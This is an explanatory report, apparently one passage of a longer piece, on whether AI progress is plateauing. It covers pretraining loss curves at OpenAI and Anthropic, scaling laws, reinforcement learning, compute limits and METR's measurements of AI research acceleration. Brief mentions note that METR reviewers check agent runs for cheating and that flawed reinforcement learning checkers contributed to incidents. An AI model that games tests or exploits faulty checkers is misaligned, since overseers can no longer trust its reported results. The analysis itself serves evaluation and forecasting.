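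The scaling laws allow a rough test of the catch-up account. By Chinchilla's formula, every hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss that training can remove. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the irreducible loss for its test code, but it must be below 0.732, the loss the internal model has reached. For three possible values of the irreducible loss, the table shows how many times GPT-4's compute a developer would need to reach a given loss with GPT-4's methods.

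| Assumed irreducible loss | Compute to match GPT-4.5 (0.876) | Compute to match GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 20× |
| 0.6 | 2.2× | 80× |
| 0.7 | 3.2× | 3,700× |

If Karpathy's tenfold figure is right, GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's compute to reach a loss that should have taken only two to three times as much. Scaling laws already account for diminishing returns, so this would be a shortfall beyond what they predict, and it would support the reports of November 2024.

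If OpenAI's training compute had grown fivefold a year since the release of GPT-4, the industry's usual rate, it would have reached about 370 times GPT-4's by November 2026. Going by the last column, that is more than enough for GPT-6.2 Astra's loss if the irreducible loss is 0.5 or 0.6. If it is 0.7, better algorithms would have to supply another factor of ten, and a threefold efficiency gain each year would supply well over that. So the steep line in METR's chart may show OpenAI returning to roughly where steady scaling would have taken it. The exponents come from older models and mostly from prose, so the exact multiples are not very reliable, but the comparison weakens the case that something new must have happened in 2026.

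The test can't separate the effect of more compute from that of better algorithms, because OpenAI has not said how much compute each model used. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the points fell on the old scaling curve, larger runs would explain the drop, while points below the curve would indicate that OpenAI had improved its algorithms.

A more dramatic possibility is that AI could speed up pretraining progress by helping with the research. By 2026 AI agents were writing much of the code at the leading companies. The best source of evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about how to interpret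 it. Earlier in 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

The timing counts against AI help as the main cause. If a large training run takes three or four months and Brockman is right about the two years of research, people did most of the work behind the spring 2026 models in 2024 and 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. AI could have contributed more to the models released in the fall.

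The next year of losses should show whether the acceleration is a catch-up or will last. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70 and thinks another burst of fundamental pretraining advances is possible as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news. If log-perplexity falls from the internal model's 0.732 at the rate of METR's fast line, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about February 2027 and 0.68 in about March. At the old rate, it would not reach 0.70 until spring 2028. A return to that slower rate would mean that the company had used up its backlog. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on the chart.

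### Could the measurement be at fault?

Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but takes the possibility seriously, since OpenAI admits that the held-out data set is small.

The test set's small size matters less than the fact that it covers only one company's code. All the models are tested on the same code, so an unusually hard passage raises every model's loss, and the differences between models are more reliable than the losses themselves. But a developer who trains on a larger share of code will probably get a better score, even if the model predicts novels or medical papers no better than before. Raschka mentions the share of code as one of the things developers still tune. The test code could also include programs written by OpenAI's own models. The ForTIFAI experiments showed that a fine-tuned model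 gives unusually high probabilities to text it has written itself, so newer models might have an advantage unrelated to better pretraining.

A change of tokenizer may hide progress in the flat years. OpenAI used a tokenizer called cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then moved to a larger one, o200k, with GPT-4o. The larger tokenizer packs more text into each token, which raises the loss per token, and the published chart may not correct for this. If o200k cut OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens (an invented figure), GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.904 × 0.95, or 0.859, on GPT-4's scale. The apparent standstill between 2023 and 2024 would then be an improvement of 0.05.

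The same correction would lower GPT-4.5's loss to 0.832 on GPT-4's scale. If the irreducible loss is 0.6, that corresponds to about seven times GPT-4's compute, compared with 2.2 times for the uncorrected loss. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the loss per character of code, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Until then, the claim that GPT-4.5 missed its scaling law rests partly on comparing losses measured with different tokenizers.

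But the switch to o200k can't explain the fall in 2026, which came almost two years later. Another tokenizer change could explain it only if the new tokenizer cut text into smaller pieces, whereas o200k cut it into larger ones. Training procedure could also have some effect. Kaplan's December article mentions that a developer can make the loss look worse without harming the finished system, for example by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, as 机器之心 reports. So if a company tuned its base models in 2024 and 2025 for later reinforcement learning, their losses might have understated its progress.

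The break in the loss also calls for caution because the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own capability index show no matching break in early 2026. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on December 5, 2026, in a note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its research reports. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so test scores can rise while the loss stays flat. According to Techkoll, OpenAI's progress may have shifted over time between pretraining and better use of output tokens. The smooth capability trend would then combine gains from reasoning in the years when the loss was flat with gains from pretraining in 2026. An artifact in the loss data would also produce the mismatch, and the indices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

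### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic's data provide a useful second check, because the company used different test data and is unlikely to have made the same measurement errors. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on December 4, 2026, in response to Pachocki. The values below are again from 机器之心, except for the release date of Fable 5.2, which its article lists as September. Anthropic announced the model in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

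| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

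Because the test data differ from OpenAI's, only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

Anthropic's loss also stayed flat for a time, but a much shorter one. Three Sonnet models over eight months had the same loss, which would be expected if the company had kept one base model and improved only the post-training. The loss was falling again by mid-2025. 机器之心 compares the 0.012 change in loss from Fable 5.2 to the internal model with the entire decline from mid-2024 to mid-2025.

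机器之心 also writes that the curve turned sharply downward in 2026. Among released models, the rate of decline changed modestly at most. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by 0.063 in 37 months, or about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell by 0.013, which is about 0.022 a year if Fable 5.2 is dated to November and 0.031 if it is dated to September. Ending with the unreleased model instead gives about 0.043 a year, but that exaggerates the change, because the earlier points are dated by public release and those models also existed inside the company for a while before then. A large drop just before April 2026 would make the break sharper than these averages suggest.

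METR reached a similar view after Kaplan's post. Techkoll reports that METR now thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That difference favors the catch-up account, since clearing a backlog at OpenAI would mainly affect OpenAI's loss. A research boost from AI agents, or a new technique known across the industry, should have made loss fall faster at both companies at about the same time and to a similar degree.

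nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts that began in 2024, applies similar reasoning to capability scores. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. People attributed only the later speedup to AI agents helping with research. But each company sped up once, at its own time, so Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. The doubling at OpenAI came while its pretraining loss was flat.

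### Training runs below 10²⁶ operations

Along with the curve, Anthropic's Kaplan and Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

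Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If training compute had then grown fivefold each year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations three years after GPT-4's release. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a twenty-fifth of that, or at most about five times GPT-4's compute, yet they are far more capable than GPT-4.

McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, though he concedes he can't see their data. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's prediction that, as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

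This directly challenges the argument from flattening returns, which assumes that developers have no cheaper source of improvement than bigger runs. The word "most" weakens the challenge slightly because it allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a forum commenter who estimates the size of training runs, thinks the exceptions are the largest models, Mythos and Fable. He guesses that the first Fable 5 model used 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He had guessed the same for the smaller Opus 4 models but has now lowered that estimate, which supports McCandlish's remark that outsiders tend to overestimate Anthropic's training compute. Nesov also thinks that improvements that became available in 2026 are worth about three times the compute.

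A figure for a single run also omits much of the compute a developer uses. Developers run thousands of experiments to find a better algorithm, and they use compute to generate synthetic data. If Anthropic distilled some of its smaller models from larger ones, as Nesov suspects, those models also benefited from compute that a count of their own training might not include. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The disclosure shows that a company can make much better models without much larger runs, but Anthropic hasn't published the numbers needed to tell whether it could do so with much less compute overall.

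### Which parts of the reports held up

The reports were most accurate about OpenAI. Except for GPT-4.5, its models had a loss close to GPT-4's until the end of 2025, and GPT-4.5 probably improved less than its compute should have allowed. Raschka cites OpenAI's chart as evidence that pretraining never plateaued. The chart supports that claim about pretraining as a method, but its middle section also shows that OpenAI, which had led the field, gained little from pretraining for almost three years.

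For Anthropic, the reports described a delay. The company never released Claude 3.5 Opus, and its released models showed no improvement in loss for eight months, but their loss had fallen again within about a year of Bloomberg's story. Google has not published a loss curve, despite calls to do so, so the claim about Gemini remains unchecked.

Later results show that pretraining was not approaching a limit set by nature or by the supply of text, although many readers of the reports concluded that it was. On the same code where GPT-4o scored 0.904 in 2024, OpenAI later reached 0.761 with a released model and 0.732 with an unreleased one. Scores could not have fallen that far if 0.9 had been near the floor. OpenAI was able to fix the problem within two years, whether it was in the company's training methods, data or allocation of chips.

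The other mistake was to treat pretraining loss as a measure of overall AI progress. Epoch AI dates the start of a faster trend in capabilities to early 2024, and Todd notes the irony that people were then saying pretraining was hitting a wall. OpenAI's o3 had a slightly higher loss than GPT-4.5 but scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, compared with GPT-4.5's 137. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that Anthropic tested the models under different configurations, but OpenAI's launch results also showed reasoning models well ahead in math and programming.

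Future flat stretches may be even harder to interpret. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits tied to the loss. If developers agree, the loss could level off because companies chose to hold it there.

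## What raised capabilities when pretraining improved little, and can it continue?

OpenAI's systems got much better between 2023 and late 2025, although its pretraining loss barely fell. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and from letting models reason longer before answering. Critics expect both methods to stop producing gains, because developers started from almost nothing and each further step costs far more. Progress had not slowed by November 2026, but the best evidence comes from one company, which has kept much of it private.

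### From a batch of attempts to an updated model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards repeats a short loop:

1. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check.
2. It writes several attempts, including its reasoning. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The checker scores each attempt, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training program subtracts the average score from each attempt's score.
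5. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.
6. The updated model moves on to new problems.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem will produce a mix of right and wrong answers in 57% of such batches. With a 1% chance, 8% of batches are mixed, and with a 0.1% chance, under 1% are. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

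The scoring doesn't favor long answers, but attempts in which the model checks its work or tries a second approach succeed more often, so training strengthens those habits. DeepSeek showed this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without first giving it examples of good reasoning. The model learned to make good use of extra inference compute. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 math competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised that to 86.7%.

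### GPT-4o and o3

The clearest case is a set of OpenAI models that Kaplan compared in December 2026. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures. The capability scores are from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they aren't interchangeable with Epoch AI's scores.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
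| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss improved by only 0.002. GPT-4.5, with its much larger pretraining run, gained 10 points. The best score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 16.6 points a year, so if the two scales are similar, 22 points is about 16 months of frontier progress. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), one consequence for Pachocki's proposed limits is that a cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the stronger o3.

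Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that "much of the gain came from reinforcement learning." The near-identical losses rule out better pretraining as the main cause, but they don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning, which o3 also used. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same pattern. They had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first of the three that could reason at length before answering.

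### Progress at fixed perplexity

Ivanov estimated how fast abilities usually rise when the loss stays constant, which three or four models from one company can't show. He used 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured each base model's log-perplexity on text and code published after all the models' training data, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a linear formula to predict a finished model's ECI score from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date.

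The date term shows that, of two models with equally good base models, the one released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so the 6.9 points are 52% of the yearly gain (interval 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading companies, a complete halt in pretraining progress would cut the pace of improvement roughly in half.

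The formula fits well, explaining 90% of the variation in scores, and the result hardly changes if perplexity is measured on web text instead of code. That is mild evidence against the worry that OpenAI's curve is misleading because it uses only code. But Ivanov is unsure that the estimate applies to the leading closed models. Downloadable models can be trained on the outputs of stronger closed ones, and the date term would count the resulting gains as progress outside pretraining even if they originated in another developer's better base model. The estimate also describes a period when developers could improve both stages. If base models stopped improving, post-training might exhaust what it can draw from them, or companies might put more effort into post-training.

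### Ord's case that the gains will run out

Toby Ord's scaling paradox concerned pretraining, but he also doubts that the methods that followed it can keep delivering such large gains. According to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Ord thinks that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning each gave a large boost that developers can't afford to repeat.

Ord objects that reinforcement learning extracts very little information from each unit of compute. In pretraining, every token comes with a correct answer. A base model with a loss of 2 learns up to 2.9 bits from each token, so 10,000 tokens supply about 29,000 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which provides at most one bit. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits per attempt. It gets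 no information about which step went wrong. For attempts a million tokens long, the gap grows to millions to one, and Ord estimates that reinforcement learning may be as little as one-millionth as efficient as pretraining.

The ratio is correct as a count of bits, but some bits are more useful than others. A verdict on a solution bears directly on solving hard problems, unlike most of what a model learns from a web page. Checkers can also give more than one bit. Running a program against 20 separate tests can give up to 20, and a model that sees the program's error messages during an attempt gets even more help.

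A different drawback of longer reasoning is that users pay for it with every question. By Wiblin's account, more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement came from giving them more time to think. If that share applied to the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, about 15 of them would come from inference compute. Increasing thinking time from nothing to one minute was affordable, but increasing it to 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary questions would take more chips than exist. Some AI agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human engineer.

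The two sources are not fully separate, since a model without the training would gain less from the extra time. Prices also fall quickly. An input token cost about a seventieth as much with o3-mini as with GPT-4.5, though o3-mini generates many more tokens.

Ord's argument looks strongest when one considers how small a share of training compute reinforcement learning started with. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can multiply that part by ten and increase the total by only 9%.

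| Share of training compute spent on reinforcement learning | Total compute after a tenfold increase in that part |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09× |
| 10% | 1.9× |
| 50% | 5.5× |

xAI said when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025 that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so for that company the cheap increases were over. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, made the same point and predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of compute spending.

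Wiblin also reports that companies were disappointed in 2025 when training on math and code mostly did not carry over to messier tasks, such as booking a flight or organizing an event. They had to train models on those tasks directly. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic now has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each a set of tasks with a way to score them. Someone has to build and check them all. Anthropic says that flawed environments contributed to some of its recent incidents, so faulty checkers are a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

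Wiblin isn't confident in the pessimistic case he sets out. Companies have always scaled one method until the returns faded and then found another, moving from pretraining to human feedback to reasoning. In 2026, pretraining again became one of the methods to scale, at least at OpenAI.

### Curves that level off

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues looked for the equivalent of a scaling law. They spent more than 400,000 hours of processing on graphics chips and found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

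*R* = *R₀* + (*A* − *R₀*) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)*ᴮ*)

- *R* is the pass rate after training with compute *C*, and *R₀* is the pass rate at the start.
- *A* is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches.
- *M* is the compute needed to get halfway there.
- *B* sets how steep the curve is.

In an invented case, *R₀* is 20%, *A* is 60%, *B* is 1 and *M* is 10,000 chip-hours. The pass rate is then 40% after 10,000 chip-hours, 56% after 100,000 and 59.6% after a million, so the last 900,000 add less than four percentage points.

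Any curve fitted to a pass rate has to level off, because the rate can't exceed 100%, so this plateau doesn't show that the model would stop improving at harder problems. Khatri and colleagues also found that larger models, longer reasoning and some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while many other changes only brought the model to the same ceiling sooner. Their curves are good evidence that one model on one set of problems has a limit, and that spending more on the same run eventually wastes money. They provide little evidence about how far a developer could get by continuing to change the base model and the problems.

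### New abilities or old ones?

In 2025, researchers disputed what reinforcement learning does to a model. Yue, Chen and colleagues asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) whether trained models could solve problems that their base models could not. They counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was right, a measure called pass@*k*. The trained models solved more problems when *k* was small, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often overtook them.

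For example, suppose a base model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Training raises its success rate on A to 50% but makes it stop using the approach that occasionally solved B.

| | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3% | over 99% |
| Trained model | 25% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning has made models far more useful but narrowed what they can do. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods mostly bring out abilities the base model already has. If so, a fixed base model would limit what reinforcement learning can achieve.

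Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA disagreed in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model never solved in any number of attempts. They argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. Wen and colleagues objected the same year that pass@*k* can overstate a base model's abilities, because a model given hundreds of attempts at a problem with a numerical answer will sometimes reach that answer through bad reasoning.

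The distinction also matters less in practice than it seems. A base model that finds a proof once in 10,000 attempts doesn't help someone who can't tell which attempt is correct. On long tasks, where a single mistake can ruin the result, succeeding reliably instead of occasionally makes whole projects possible. The open mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026 don't settle the question, because OpenAI's base models had also improved by then, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes.

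### Chips, power and money

Every method so far needs compute, so physical limits on compute would affect all of them. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity was the tightest constraint. A single site might get 1 to 5 gigawatts (a large nuclear reactor produces about one), and a company could get more by spreading a run across several regions. The supply of chips would allow a somewhat larger run than electricity would. In August 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

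Most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a company starting there could increase its training compute at least 2,000-fold before reaching Epoch AI's figure. At fivefold growth a year, that would take almost five years. Physical limits on the size of a single run therefore don't explain any slowdown before the end of the decade. Physical limits may constrain a company's total compute sooner, since experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers all use the same chips.

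Money could become the limit first. If the cost of the largest run tripled every year from today's $500 million, it would pass $1 trillion in about seven years. Revenue has so far grown fast enough to support higher spending. Todd estimates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized eightfold rate in 2026. The eightfold rate can't last, because an industry earning $100 billion a year and growing that fast would exceed world economic output in less than four years.

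Wiblin expects resource limits to tighten between 2028 and 2032. Until then, the industry can take chips, power and technical staff from other uses. By 2032, at current growth rates, it would already have most of what it could take, and further growth would depend on building new chip factories. He thinks AI would still improve after that, but more slowly. This is the strongest version of the argument from flattening returns, and it puts the slowdown several years later than most people who called a plateau had in mind.

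### Better algorithms

The argument also assumes that developers have no cheaper source of improvement, but the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues put many models and benchmarks on a single capability scale, the method behind the ECI, and estimated that the compute needed fell about sixfold a year. An older estimate, based on how well models predict text, was about threefold a year.

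With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, a developer's effective compute grows 30-fold a year. Under scaling laws, each multiplication of effective compute by a given factor brings a similar improvement, so the pace of improvement depends on the logarithm of the annual growth factor.

| Growth in training compute per year | Growth in effective compute | Pace, compared with the first row |
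|---|---|---|
| 5× | 30× | 100% |
| 2× | 12× | 73% |
| None | 6× | 53% |

By this estimate, progress would continue at about half speed even if training runs stopped growing. The last row is optimistic, though, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and a company with no new chips would run fewer of them. Some improvements also help only at large scale. And because the estimate is based on test scores, some of the gains it attributes to algorithms may come from better data or longer reasoning.

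Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Sixfold yearly gains compound to about 500-fold over three and a half years, which is at least a hundred times the increase in training compute from GPT-4 to most of the 2026 Claude models.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Algorithms could improve even faster if AI does part of the research. METR sent a small team to Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026 to find out whether AI is doing so. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal benchmark scores, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

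METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

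Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speedup, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by the old rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

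METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of the speedup, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One candidate is a late move to large-scale reinforcement learning, which nostalgebraist had suggested based on Anthropic's scores. If so, the first part of the speedup would be the kind of one-time gain that Ord describes.

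Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. METR says AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

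A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup for the researchers themselves, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Progress comes from compute and algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the extra speed. With Ho's sixfold figure and fivefold growth in compute, they would have to improve 2.9 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
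2. Finding algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, the effective amount of labor has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Each new improvement is harder to find than the last, so after several months of faster progress the figure might be about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12-fold, which is close. But the second step depends heavily on the share of discovery work attributed to labor. With the 2.9 figure, labor would have to increase about 5-fold if that share were two-thirds, and 24-fold if it were one-third.

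Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details here too. But in Cotra's third step, AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the doubled pace, because ideas keep getting harder to find and the human workforce grows no faster than before.

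## Do measurements of AI capability show a plateau?

The two broadest measures of AI capability, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), began rising faster in 2024 and had not leveled off by late 2026. These measures mostly cover programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. Data from inside AI companies suggest that in everyday work, systems handle much shorter tasks and are improving more slowly.

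### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon rates an AI system by the length of task it can complete, measured in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can score each result.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Where no reliable times exist, METR uses estimates.
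3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵝ*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures imply that β is about 0.81. By this curve, GPT-5 would complete 89% of ten-minute tasks, 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

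The term "time horizon" often misleads people. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a system with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour math problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

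The measure leaves out much of what makes real work hard. METR's tasks have clear goals and need no knowledge of a particular company, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but time horizons of very different lengths.

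The human completion times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for this. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

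Doubling the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones. So raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier growth may have come from this easier range, but growth since April 2025 can't have, because o3 already had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes.

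### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

The ECI combines 37 benchmarks, by Todd's count. A simple average wouldn't work, because different models have taken different tests and the easy tests stop distinguishing between good models. Epoch AI instead uses a method from exam scoring called item response theory. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index of math questions:

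chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A program finds the values that best fit all the results at once. The ECI applies the same idea to scores on whole benchmarks. The table shows a made-up example with *a* = 1.

| Model's ability | Score on an easy test (*b* = 0) | Score on a hard test (*b* = 4) |
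|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

Ability rises by the same amount in each row. Someone who looked only at the easy test would think progress had stopped, even while scores on the hard test were making some of their largest gains. A combined index avoids this false plateau as long as researchers keep adding harder tests.

Epoch AI fixes the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The points have no meaning outside the index, so a score of 160 doesn't indicate how many hours of work a system can do or how much money it can save. The index also can't detect progress, or a lack of it, in skills that its benchmarks don't test.

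### Faster growth since 2024

METR originally found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. METR (2026) found that the new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, but that horizons had recently doubled faster, about every three and a half months. At that rate, horizons grow almost 11-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate.

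The tasks then became too easy to measure the best models precisely. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the suite had few very long tasks and the best models solved almost everything in it.

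METR responded in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had reached about a work week and was still doubling every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is approximate because most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

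The ECI changed pace at about the same time. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score became 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizon became 40% faster that October. Both dates roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models. A later analysis by Epoch AI put the growth of the best score at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. (The 16.6 points a year cited earlier comes from a different fit.)

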